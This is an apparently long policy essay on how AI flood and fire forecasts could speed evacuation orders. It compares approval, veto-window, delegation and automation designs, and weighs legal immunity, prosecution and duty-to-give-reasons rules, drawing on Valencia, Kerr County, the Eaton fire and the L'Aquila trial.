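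Some people want Spain to go further. In *Hacia una necesaria reformulación de los avisos y alertas*, Rivera (2026), a retired AEMET forecaster, writes that the Valencia flood reopened the debate about how to improve warnings and alerts for extreme weather, and argues that the country needs to rethink them. Planetary Security Initiative (2025) wants early warning to be a legal guarantee instead of a policy promise. A legal duty to warn would help only if the law also specified who has to issue the warning. According to Actualidad Valencia's *La Generalitat incorpora demandas de las víctimas de la DANA* (2026), Valencia's government was preparing its own civil protection law in September 2026 and expected every municipal flood and fire plan to be in place that year.

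Texas has concentrated on sirens and summer camps. A state law signed in September 2025 requires cities or counties in certain flood-prone areas to install, maintain and operate sirens, according to the Texas Water Development Board's *Senate Bill 3 Implementation*. In Kerr County the new emergency coordinator, Shorey Harmon, decides when to sound them, using weather service reports and river gauges. Satija and Grunau (2026), in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*, reported on 2 July that the exact rules were still a "work in progress" and that Harmon was the only employee listed on his office's website. It is not clear who would decide if he were ill, as his predecessor was in 2025. Stuart Gross, an official in the nearby city of Ingram, would prefer an automatic system to one that depends on "somebody who actually has to push the button".

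The sirens sounded two weeks later, when the area flooded again. State senator Paul Bettencourt wrote that they warned people who heard them to get to higher ground, according to KERA News' *As flooding returns to Hill Country, Texas lawmakers say new safety laws* (2026). Bettencourt co-wrote some of the flood legislation, so he is not neutral. One person had died by the time KTTZ (2026) reported on the flooding.

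The rule for camps may matter more. Overnight youth camps in Texas must now move campers to higher ground when forecasters issue a flood warning. A forecaster can therefore start a small evacuation without anyone in the county having to decide. This is a fairly easy case for delegation, because a needless move means a bad night's sleep and some risk in the dark for the children, and camps can plan the route in advance.

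Los Angeles County has divided the work more clearly. *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026), a progress report by the county's chief executive, sets out the roles. The fire department chooses the zones, the sheriff's department carries out the evacuation, and the emergency office sends the messages. Firefighters and deputies in the field may start an evacuation themselves. The county is to train them to tell the command post when they do, so that the command post can issue an official order or warning.

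In the Eaton fire, deputies were evacuating people from west of Lake Avenue by 1:00 a.m. If one of them had reported this, and the command post had then taken 67 minutes to send the alerts, as it did later that night, they would have gone out at 2:07, 78 minutes earlier than they did.

The fire department has also adopted a policy of putting neighbouring zones under a warning whenever it orders a zone to evacuate, so nobody has to make a second decision under pressure. But in August 2026, 19 months after the fire, department heads were still reviewing a draft of the main evacuation document.

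### How a veto window would work

Delegation gives the decision to somebody who can make it sooner. A veto window deals with orders that officials neither refuse nor give.

Suppose officials approve an order in 10 minutes in four cases out of five, but take 120 minutes in the fifth. The mean is (4 × 10 + 120) / 5, or 32 minutes. With a 10-minute veto window, the order goes out after 10 minutes unless somebody stops it. This saves a mean of 22 minutes, all of it from the fifth case, where the window saves 110. Without the window, one order in five would be 25 minutes too late in the gorge town, where the official has 95 minutes to decide, even though the mean is well under that limit.

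The drawback is that needless orders also go out unless somebody stops them. Suppose software prepares an evacuation order for the town 100 times, and a flood follows 20 times. Each evacuation costs 1 unit. If a flood comes, the evacuation prevents a loss of 20 units, or 16 if the order is late. An official who checks the evidence can recognise and stop half of the 80 needless orders, perhaps by noticing a broken gauge. The table shows the cost of the evacuations plus the losses from floods.

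| | Official checks every order | Official is absent | Official lets every order through unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 76 | 400 | 100 |
| Veto window | 60 | 100 | 100 |

When approval is needed and the official is absent, no order goes out, and people are still at home when every flood hits. With a veto window, the order goes out whether the official is absent or careless, and the town pays for 40 evacuations that a proper check would have stopped.

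The veto window looks good here because evacuating causes little loss. If each evacuation caused a loss of 5 units, the total loss with the window would be 300 if the official checks and 500 if not, compared with 400 if the town never evacuated. The window would then be worthwhile only if the town could rely on the official to check. Evacuating on the forecast alone breaks even at a loss of 4 units per evacuation, which is the 20% chance of a flood multiplied by the loss of 20 units if the town floods without evacuating. An order should therefore go out without a reply only if it would be worth giving on the forecast alone.

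Some buildings already have a veto window for evacuations. The US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, allows a "positive alarm sequence", in which trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge a detector's signal and then up to three minutes to investigate. The evacuation alarm sounds if nobody acknowledges the signal in time, or if staff don't reset the system before the investigation period ends. Evacuating a building needlessly does little harm, so this use fits the rule well. It is unclear whether any authority has tried a veto window for a whole town, where an evacuation can cause deaths on the roads.

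An order that goes out unless someone stops it might have helped in Kerr County. If the weather service's 1:14 a.m. warning had started a 10-minute window for stopping a prepared order to the riverside camps, the order would have gone out at 1:24, about 96 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt. But the same system would have prepared an order after each of the eight earlier warnings, and with nobody awake to stop them, all of those orders would have gone out.

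A veto window also lets everyone see who held back an order. When an order needs approval, an official can hold it back by waiting, without signing anything. With a veto window, the order goes out unless the official acts to stop it. An official who expected a tenth of the blame for a missed order when approval was required might expect nearly all of it with a veto window.

Sending the order automatically unless an official stops it should discourage delay, but it may also make officials too reluctant to stop an order they know is wrong. If the system has a "hold" button, a fearful official could press it repeatedly and cause the same delay as before. The system should allow at most one short extension and let the official send the order immediately, since even 10 minutes is a long time in a flash flood.

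### Who is still in charge?

A faster system might leave officials with less control than they appear to have. Four questions help to test this:

1. Do people who answer to the public choose the threshold for action?
2. Can they stop the action in time?
3. Do they know enough to judge it?
4. Can they change the rule afterwards?

| Design | Threshold | Stopping it | Knowledge | Changing the rule |
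|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each order | Often unwritten, and may vary from night to night | Yes, by doing nothing | Weak if the official sees only a recommendation | Yes, if there is a written rule to change |
| Veto window | Yes, beforehand | Only if somebody is awake and the window is long enough | Weak unless the evidence comes with the order | Yes |
| Delegation | Yes, if elected officials set limits for the officer | The officer can hold back, but a mayor may cancel too late | Usually good, because the officer is close to the facts | Yes, and they can withdraw the power |
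| Full automation | Yes, beforehand | No | Only before and after the event | Yes, if they can see how the system performed |

Requiring an official to approve each order can fail two of these tests, even though it seems to leave people most in control. A mayor who signs an evacuation order at 3 a.m. because software recommends it may not know how high a probability triggers the recommendation, and may have no way to question the forecast. A veto window with a published threshold and a clear display of the evidence could give that mayor more real authority.

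Full automation fails the second test in every case. People accept it anyway for earthquake alerts because there are only seconds to act and getting under a table is harmless. Those reasons don't apply to evacuating a city before a hurricane, when there is more time to act and the evacuation itself can cause harm.

Critics could object that a veto people never use is authority in name only. Santoro (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* By the time a human reviewer sees an AI system's output, the system's designers have already set its goals and trade-offs, so the reviewer may approve results without knowing what produced them. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for treating such a review as enough.

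People with a veto may rarely use it. Britain's House of Commons can annul many government regulations within 40 days, but after doing so in 1979 it went more than four decades without annulling another. Automation bias could make an emergency official just as passive. An official who has let 30 orders through may have judged them all sound or read none of them.

An emergency office can test whether an official's review catches mistakes by planting errors in drills, such as a physically impossible gauge reading. An official who normally catches half of these errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five misses would be strong evidence that the official either isn't looking or doesn't have the information to judge. Los Angeles County already holds monthly drills in which duty officers practise writing and sending alerts, and could add such errors to them.

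Catalan News' *Catalonia issues five emergency mobile alerts in storm-hit January* reports that Catalonia sent 16 alerts for drills and tests in 2025, as well as 59 for real dangers. Ordinary tests like these can show that a message reaches phones, but not that anyone would stop a bad one. Drills with planted errors could check that, but they should run on a system that cannot reach the public, since Hawaii's false missile alert went out during a drill.

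After each real order, an auditor from outside the emergency office should check whether the official opened the evidence before the veto window closed. The auditor should also check stopped orders, including those for dangers that never arrived, because an official who stops an order without opening the evidence may be right only by luck. If the official never opens the evidence, the office should go back to requiring approval or give the veto to someone else.

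Santoro's own remedy is to set more limits before a system starts work, including thresholds for calling in a human reviewer and automatic pauses when results look abnormal. For example, a flood system could lose its power to act when no official replies if it prepared three needless orders in a month. These measures answer much of the objection, but an official who confidently rejects a false order in a drill may still be afraid to do so when a mistake could kill people.

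### When an app warns people first

Companies can now reach people directly, as Google does with its earthquake alerts and wildfire maps, but all these designs assume that people are waiting to hear from officials. During the fires of January 2025, many people in Los Angeles followed Watch Duty, a non-profit app whose staff and volunteers monitor emergency radio traffic.

Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes an imagined flood in which an AI system predicts which streets will flood and alerts residents' phones, while a navigation app directs them around the water. Emergency managers are still meeting to assess the danger when they realise that people are already leaving. They then have to check the app's routes and make their own messages consistent with them.

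In that story the early warning might save lives, but the lack of coordination causes trouble. The app could send thousands of cars down a road that the fire service needs, or tell people to drive when officials are about to tell them to go upstairs. In a flood like Valencia's, that second conflict could be deadly.

Such an app would do badly on the four questions, because a company chooses the threshold and officials cannot stop the message or change the rule afterwards. This matters less when the app only gives facts, because residents still decide what to do. But an app that tells people to leave and which road to take is close to giving an evacuation order.

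A company's warning could make officials act sooner, because everyone could compare when it reached their phones with when the official alert did, and a long delay would be harder to defend. The warning could also make officials slower if they assumed the app had already dealt with the problem, much as regional staff in Valencia assumed the river authority would deal with it.

It would be a mistake to let officials hold back private warnings until they have decided what to say, though they might want that power. Any delay on their side, whether from overload or fear of blame, would then delay the company's warning too. Companies should instead give emergency offices the same forecast at least as early as the public gets it, and publish their thresholds and error rates. They should also leave instructions such as "evacuate" to officials, except when there are only seconds to act. Residents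 would still need the official order, because an app reaches only the people who use it and cannot close a road or send a bus.

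## Do legal protection and written reasons make officials act sooner?

A duty officer who can order an evacuation, or a mayor who has ten minutes to stop one, may end up in court over the result. Lawmakers can change what officials fear by protecting those who decide in an emergency, punishing those who fail to act, or requiring all officials to give their reasons when they decide. Italy's experience suggests that the threat of punishment leads to more warnings, many of them needless. The evidence that legal protection makes officials issue orders faster is much weaker.

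### What does immunity cover?

US law protects many official decisions by granting immunity for "discretionary" acts, which involve personal judgment. LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts* explains that the federal government and most states keep this immunity so that courts do not second-guess policy decisions through lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, someone harmed by a federal employee's negligence at work can generally sue only the United States, not the employee. A weather service forecaster who sends a needless flash flood warning therefore has little reason to fear being sued personally for damages.

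California gives state and local officials similar protection. *Immunities for California public entities and their employees*, published in Advocate, notes that public employees are generally immune for discretionary acts, even if they abused that discretion. But courts have limited this rule to basic policy decisions, and an evacuation order at 3 a.m. may look more like an operational decision. The state's Emergency Services Act provides a separate immunity, which Southwestern Law School (2022) describes as broader, citing a 1989 ruling. It covers both using discretion and "the failure to exercise or perform" it (Public.Law, *Government Code section 8655*).

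Under another California law, the governor may issue a warning based on a scientifically valid earthquake prediction, and the state is not liable for injuries that result from issuing or not issuing it. Local governments have the same protection whether they act on the warning or refuse to. The law's stated aim, as published in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), is to let agencies act responsibly "without fear of consequent financial liabilities".

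These laws protect inaction as much as action, so they don't necessarily make officials act sooner. In the action-threshold model, an official who cares only about blame, and bears a tenth of it for a missed order, has a threshold of 33%. Halving the blame for both kinds of mistake leaves that threshold unchanged. If the official gives society's losses the same weight as blame, halving the blame lowers the threshold from 8.7% to 7.0%, because residents' safety then counts for more relative to blame. Immunity that covered only orders would have a larger effect, since halving the blame for needless orders alone lowers the 33% threshold to 20%.

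Immunity from damages also does not protect officials from voters, inquiries or prosecutors. It best addresses the worry about lawsuits that a newspaper attributed to the mayor of New Orleans before Katrina, but it could have helped him only if he knew about it and trusted it.

*Earthquake Hazards and Local Government Liability* (Margerum, 1979) combined interviews in six places, five of which had recently had an earthquake, with a survey of 88 local governments in four western states. Many officials were unsure about their liability. They disagreed about who would be liable in hypothetical cases, and many thought the law too unpredictable to guide a decision. Liability was rarely the most important factor in their choices, and it encouraged some to reduce hazards but discouraged others. The study is old and mostly about unsafe buildings, and it did not measure how quickly officials gave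 orders, so it offers little support for the idea that immunity speeds up evacuations.

Margerum's more useful finding is that a government was more likely to be liable for a hazard it knew about than for one it had never discovered, which gave it a reason not to look for hazards. Flood software could create the same problem, since a city that buys it also gets a dated record of the warnings it received. Immunity might therefore do more to persuade cities to adopt AI warnings than to make officials issue orders sooner.

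### The L'Aquila trial

The best-known prosecution over disaster advice followed the earthquake that killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for about six months, and a local technician had been predicting a large earthquake. On 31 March, the day after a tremor of magnitude 4.0, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of experts in the city.

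Prosecutors later charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, then the department's deputy head, with manslaughter. LSE (2012) reports that prosecutors and victims' families accused the seven of failing to assess the risk and then communicate it to the public. Many people abroad instead thought the seven were on trial for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do.

In October 2012 the court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019) summarise its reasoning in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, though two of the three work for the Civil Protection Department and are critical of the verdict. The court held the seven responsible for 29 of the deaths. These 29 people would normally have left their homes after a small tremor but stayed indoors that night, which the court attributed to reassuring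 messages.

An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The judges accepted that official reassurance had kept some victims indoors, but they blamed only De Bernardinis, who had given a reassuring television interview before the experts met. According to *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication*, at least two television stations and a newspaper reported the interview the next morning as if the scientists had made his statements. The judges assessed the scientists by the science of the time, which gave no reason to think the tremors had made a major earthquake more likely. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November 2015.

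So the only conviction that survived was for unfounded reassurance, not for a missed forecast or order. An expert who read the final judgments could reasonably conclude that being honest about uncertainty is safe. But the scientists spent two years under a six-year sentence before the appeal court cleared them, and during that time other experts had to give advice without knowing how the case would end.

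### More alerts, and more needless ones

Three months after the 2012 verdict, a week of tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany led one mayor to evacuate a town centre. Neighbouring councils then advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters, and hospitals and care homes moved everyone out. No major earthquake came. Franco Gabrielli, the head of Civil Protection, calls such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence" in the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013). His spokesperson says that scientists would now report a risk between zero and 40% as 40%, even if they thought it was closer to zero.

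Both worked for the department whose former deputy head had just been convicted, so they were hardly neutral. The president of the national geophysics institute agreed that the convictions had a big impact, but also thought officials had communicated the scientists' assessment badly. The alarm started with one council's tweet telling people to sleep away from home.

If experts exaggerate, an official can't rely on a set probability as the point at which to act, because a stated 40% chance might mean a real 40% or almost none. Fear of prison wouldn't lead an AI system to exaggerate, but a supplier worried about lawsuits could tune the system to overstate the danger.

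Italy's rain and flood alerts show some evidence of the same effect before the L'Aquila verdict. *The legal status of Uncertainty* (Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues, 2011) links a rise in alerts to an earlier trial of civil protection officials over a deadly 2006 storm in Vibo Valentia that the forecast had missed.

| Year | Alerts | Heavy-rain events | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% |
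| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% |

Alerts rose by 143% between 2006 and 2009, while heavy-rain events rose by only 35%. This fits the idea that officials were protecting themselves, but they were also still learning to use an alert system that had started only in September 2005, and Altamura and colleagues acknowledge that four years of data are not robust. The false-alert figures are even less reliable. They match the number of alerts minus the number of events, which is correct only if officials issued an alert for every event. If they missed some, the true share of false alerts was higher.

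Italian law gives officials strong reasons to issue an alert. The criminal code treats anyone who fails in a legal duty to prevent an event as having caused it, and prosecutors must pursue any crime they find. The mayor of Sarno, the town worst hit by landslides that killed 159 people in 1998, received a five-year sentence in 2013 for not ordering an evacuation (Scolobig, 2015, *The dark side of risk and crisis communication*). In the model, such a law lowers the threshold for acting in two ways, by increasing the blame for failing to order an evacuation and by putting most of that blame on one named person.

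The law can also give officials good reason to issue a warning. According to Blitz Quotidiano (2013), people in Garfagnana left their homes in 1985 after a televised earthquake alert, no earthquake came, and Civil Protection was accused of causing a false alarm. The same article describes such a charge as one that would be much easier to face than those brought after the L'Aquila earthquake.

Prosecution therefore probably makes officials act sooner, even when an earlier order would be unwise. This matters less for sending a phone message than for evacuating a hospital, because a needless evacuation can kill patients.

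### Act, or write down why not

A **duty to act or give reasons** can also make inaction visible. When an AI recommends an action, the official must, within a set time, either take it or record why not. This is less drastic than a veto window because no order goes out unless someone has approved it.

In the town below the gorge, the AI's analysis arrives at minute 10 and the evacuation order has to go out by minute 105. The rule might give the mayor until minute 40 to order the evacuation or record a reason for waiting, such as "The bridge gauge looks broken. A crew is checking it and I will decide by minute 70." If the mayor does neither, the decision passes to a deputy. Writing such a note takes a minute for an official who has a reason to wait, and longer for one who is only avoiding the decision.

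Logs like Climate RADAR's record what the software recommended, and this duty would add the official's response. That should raise the official's share of the blame for a missed order, because nobody could later claim that the advice went unseen or that someone else was dealing with it. In the model, a rise in that share from a tenth to a half lowers the threshold from 33% to 9.1%.

The pressure could easily make officials too quick to act. If the official bears all the blame for a missed order and the AI's recommendation also halves the blame for a needless one, the official's threshold for acting falls to 2.4%, about half the level society would want. The official would then accept any recommendation made at a higher probability, so whoever set the AI's threshold would in effect be making the town's decision.

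Scolobig describes a similar pattern in Italy, where passing a rainfall threshold does not automatically trigger an alert because experts and local authorities are supposed to assess each case. Emergency managers who feared prosecution treated the threshold as a fixed rule instead of using their own judgment. They did not have to write down reasons for departing from it, and such a requirement would probably have made them even less willing to do so.

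If officials must give written reasons only when they refuse the AI's advice, approval takes one click while refusal takes a paragraph that a prosecutor may read. One remedy is to require a short reason for agreeing as well, such as which gauge or map the official checked. The emergency office could also publish how often refusals turned out to be right, so that officials see the sound refusals as well as the disastrous ones. These measures would help little if writing the reasons used up the time for the decision, and an official who expects a trial might spend half an hour consulting a lawyer. Officials could instead record a voice note, which would be quicker than filling in a form.

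The wording of the duty also affects immunity. In *Berkovitz v. United States*, a polio vaccine case summarised by vLex, the Supreme Court held that discretionary immunity does not protect a federal agency that fails to follow a specific mandatory directive. By the same logic, a rule that officials "must evacuate" when the AI recommends it could remove protection from an official who rightly refuses. A duty to act or give reasons leaves the choice discretionary, although an official who records no answer might still be unprotected. State laws differ, but Margerum found that mandatory duties could also override some immunities in California, which gave local governments a reason to avoid creating such duties. Cities may resist a duty to act or give reasons on the same grounds.

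It is unclear whether any emergency service uses the full rule. US transport safety law has a much slower version. Under Title 49 of the US Code, the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) makes to the department within 90 days, and give reasons for refusing one. This shows that a government can work under such a duty, but not that a mayor could do so in half an hour.

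### Inquiries that look for causes

The NTSB also looks for causes instead of culprits. Finland's law on safety investigations states that their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to allocate legal liability. Hirvonen (2023) argues in *Just accountability structures* that governments should learn from this approach when they automate decisions.

The argument is that punishment can make it harder for organisations to learn from accidents. Accidents in complex systems usually have several causes, but a trial tends to focus on one person's fault. The organisation can then replace that person without fixing the faulty software or procedure, and other staff keep quiet about their own mistakes and near misses. Hirvonen saw this risk in Finland's rules for automated decisions, which require agencies to identify the people responsible for a system. Finnish officials can face criminal punishment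 for mistakes in office.

European aviation tries to avoid this with a "just culture". Under a 2014 EU regulation, employers may not penalise staff for safety problems they report, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. A similar rule for floods would protect an official who misjudged an unclear forecast and reported the mistake, but not one who knowingly ignored a clear warning.

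The evidence for this approach is stronger on reporting than on preventing accidents. Hirvonen cites research on British train companies, which found that a culture of blame made front-line staff reluctant to report incidents to their superiors, and that almost all staff wanted a confidential reporting system. This supports the claim that people withhold information when they fear blame, but it doesn't show how many accidents open reporting prevents. Flying has become much safer in the decades that investigators have worked this way, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved.

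Investigators also need the power to demand records, because witnesses who still face lawsuits have reason to be careful even when an inquiry promises not to assign blame. McChrystal Group's review of the Eaton fire avoided assigning blame, but staff still gave conflicting accounts, which phone records later clarified only in part.

### What families can reasonably ask for

For people who lost relatives, a list of lessons may not be enough. Scolobig reports that after Storm Xynthia flooded a French coastal town in 2010 and killed 29 people, the victims' relatives wanted to know who had allowed homes in such a dangerous place and why no proper warning had come. In L'Aquila, survivors and relatives complained within six days that official reassurance had cost lives. An inquiry that refuses on principle to say who was responsible can look like officials protecting each other. Altadena residents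 made a similar complaint about Citygate's investigation of the Eaton fire.

A trial can also uncover problems that officials would rather not examine. In *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, Imperiale and Vanclay studied the trial documents and concluded that the legal process had revealed inadequate disaster governance. In Valencia, much of what the public knows about the late alert comes from a criminal investigation.

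Immunity can leave victims' families without compensation. The Congressional Research Service notes that a US federal employee generally remains immune even when an exception bars the victim from recovering damages from the government. A family whose relative died after a discretionary decision may then have nobody to sue. By contrast, the first L'Aquila judgment ordered €8 million in compensation to victims' families.

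Hirvonen accepts much of this objection. Officials exercise public power over people who cannot switch governments as they might switch airlines, so the rule of law requires somebody to answer for that power. Hirvonen would keep individual responsibility, reserve criminal liability for the more serious failures, and pay more attention to victims. Hirvonen also thinks it is too early to copy aviation's rules directly.

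Learning and accountability conflict less if governments separate them. US law bars the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages, but courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected. A flood inquiry could similarly keep officials' candid explanations out of court while leaving forecasts, call logs and recorded reasons open to prosecutors and families. The state could also compensate families without requiring them to prove that a particular official was at fault. That would not satisfy those who want a conviction, but victims would no longer go uncompensated because the law protected an official's honest mistake.
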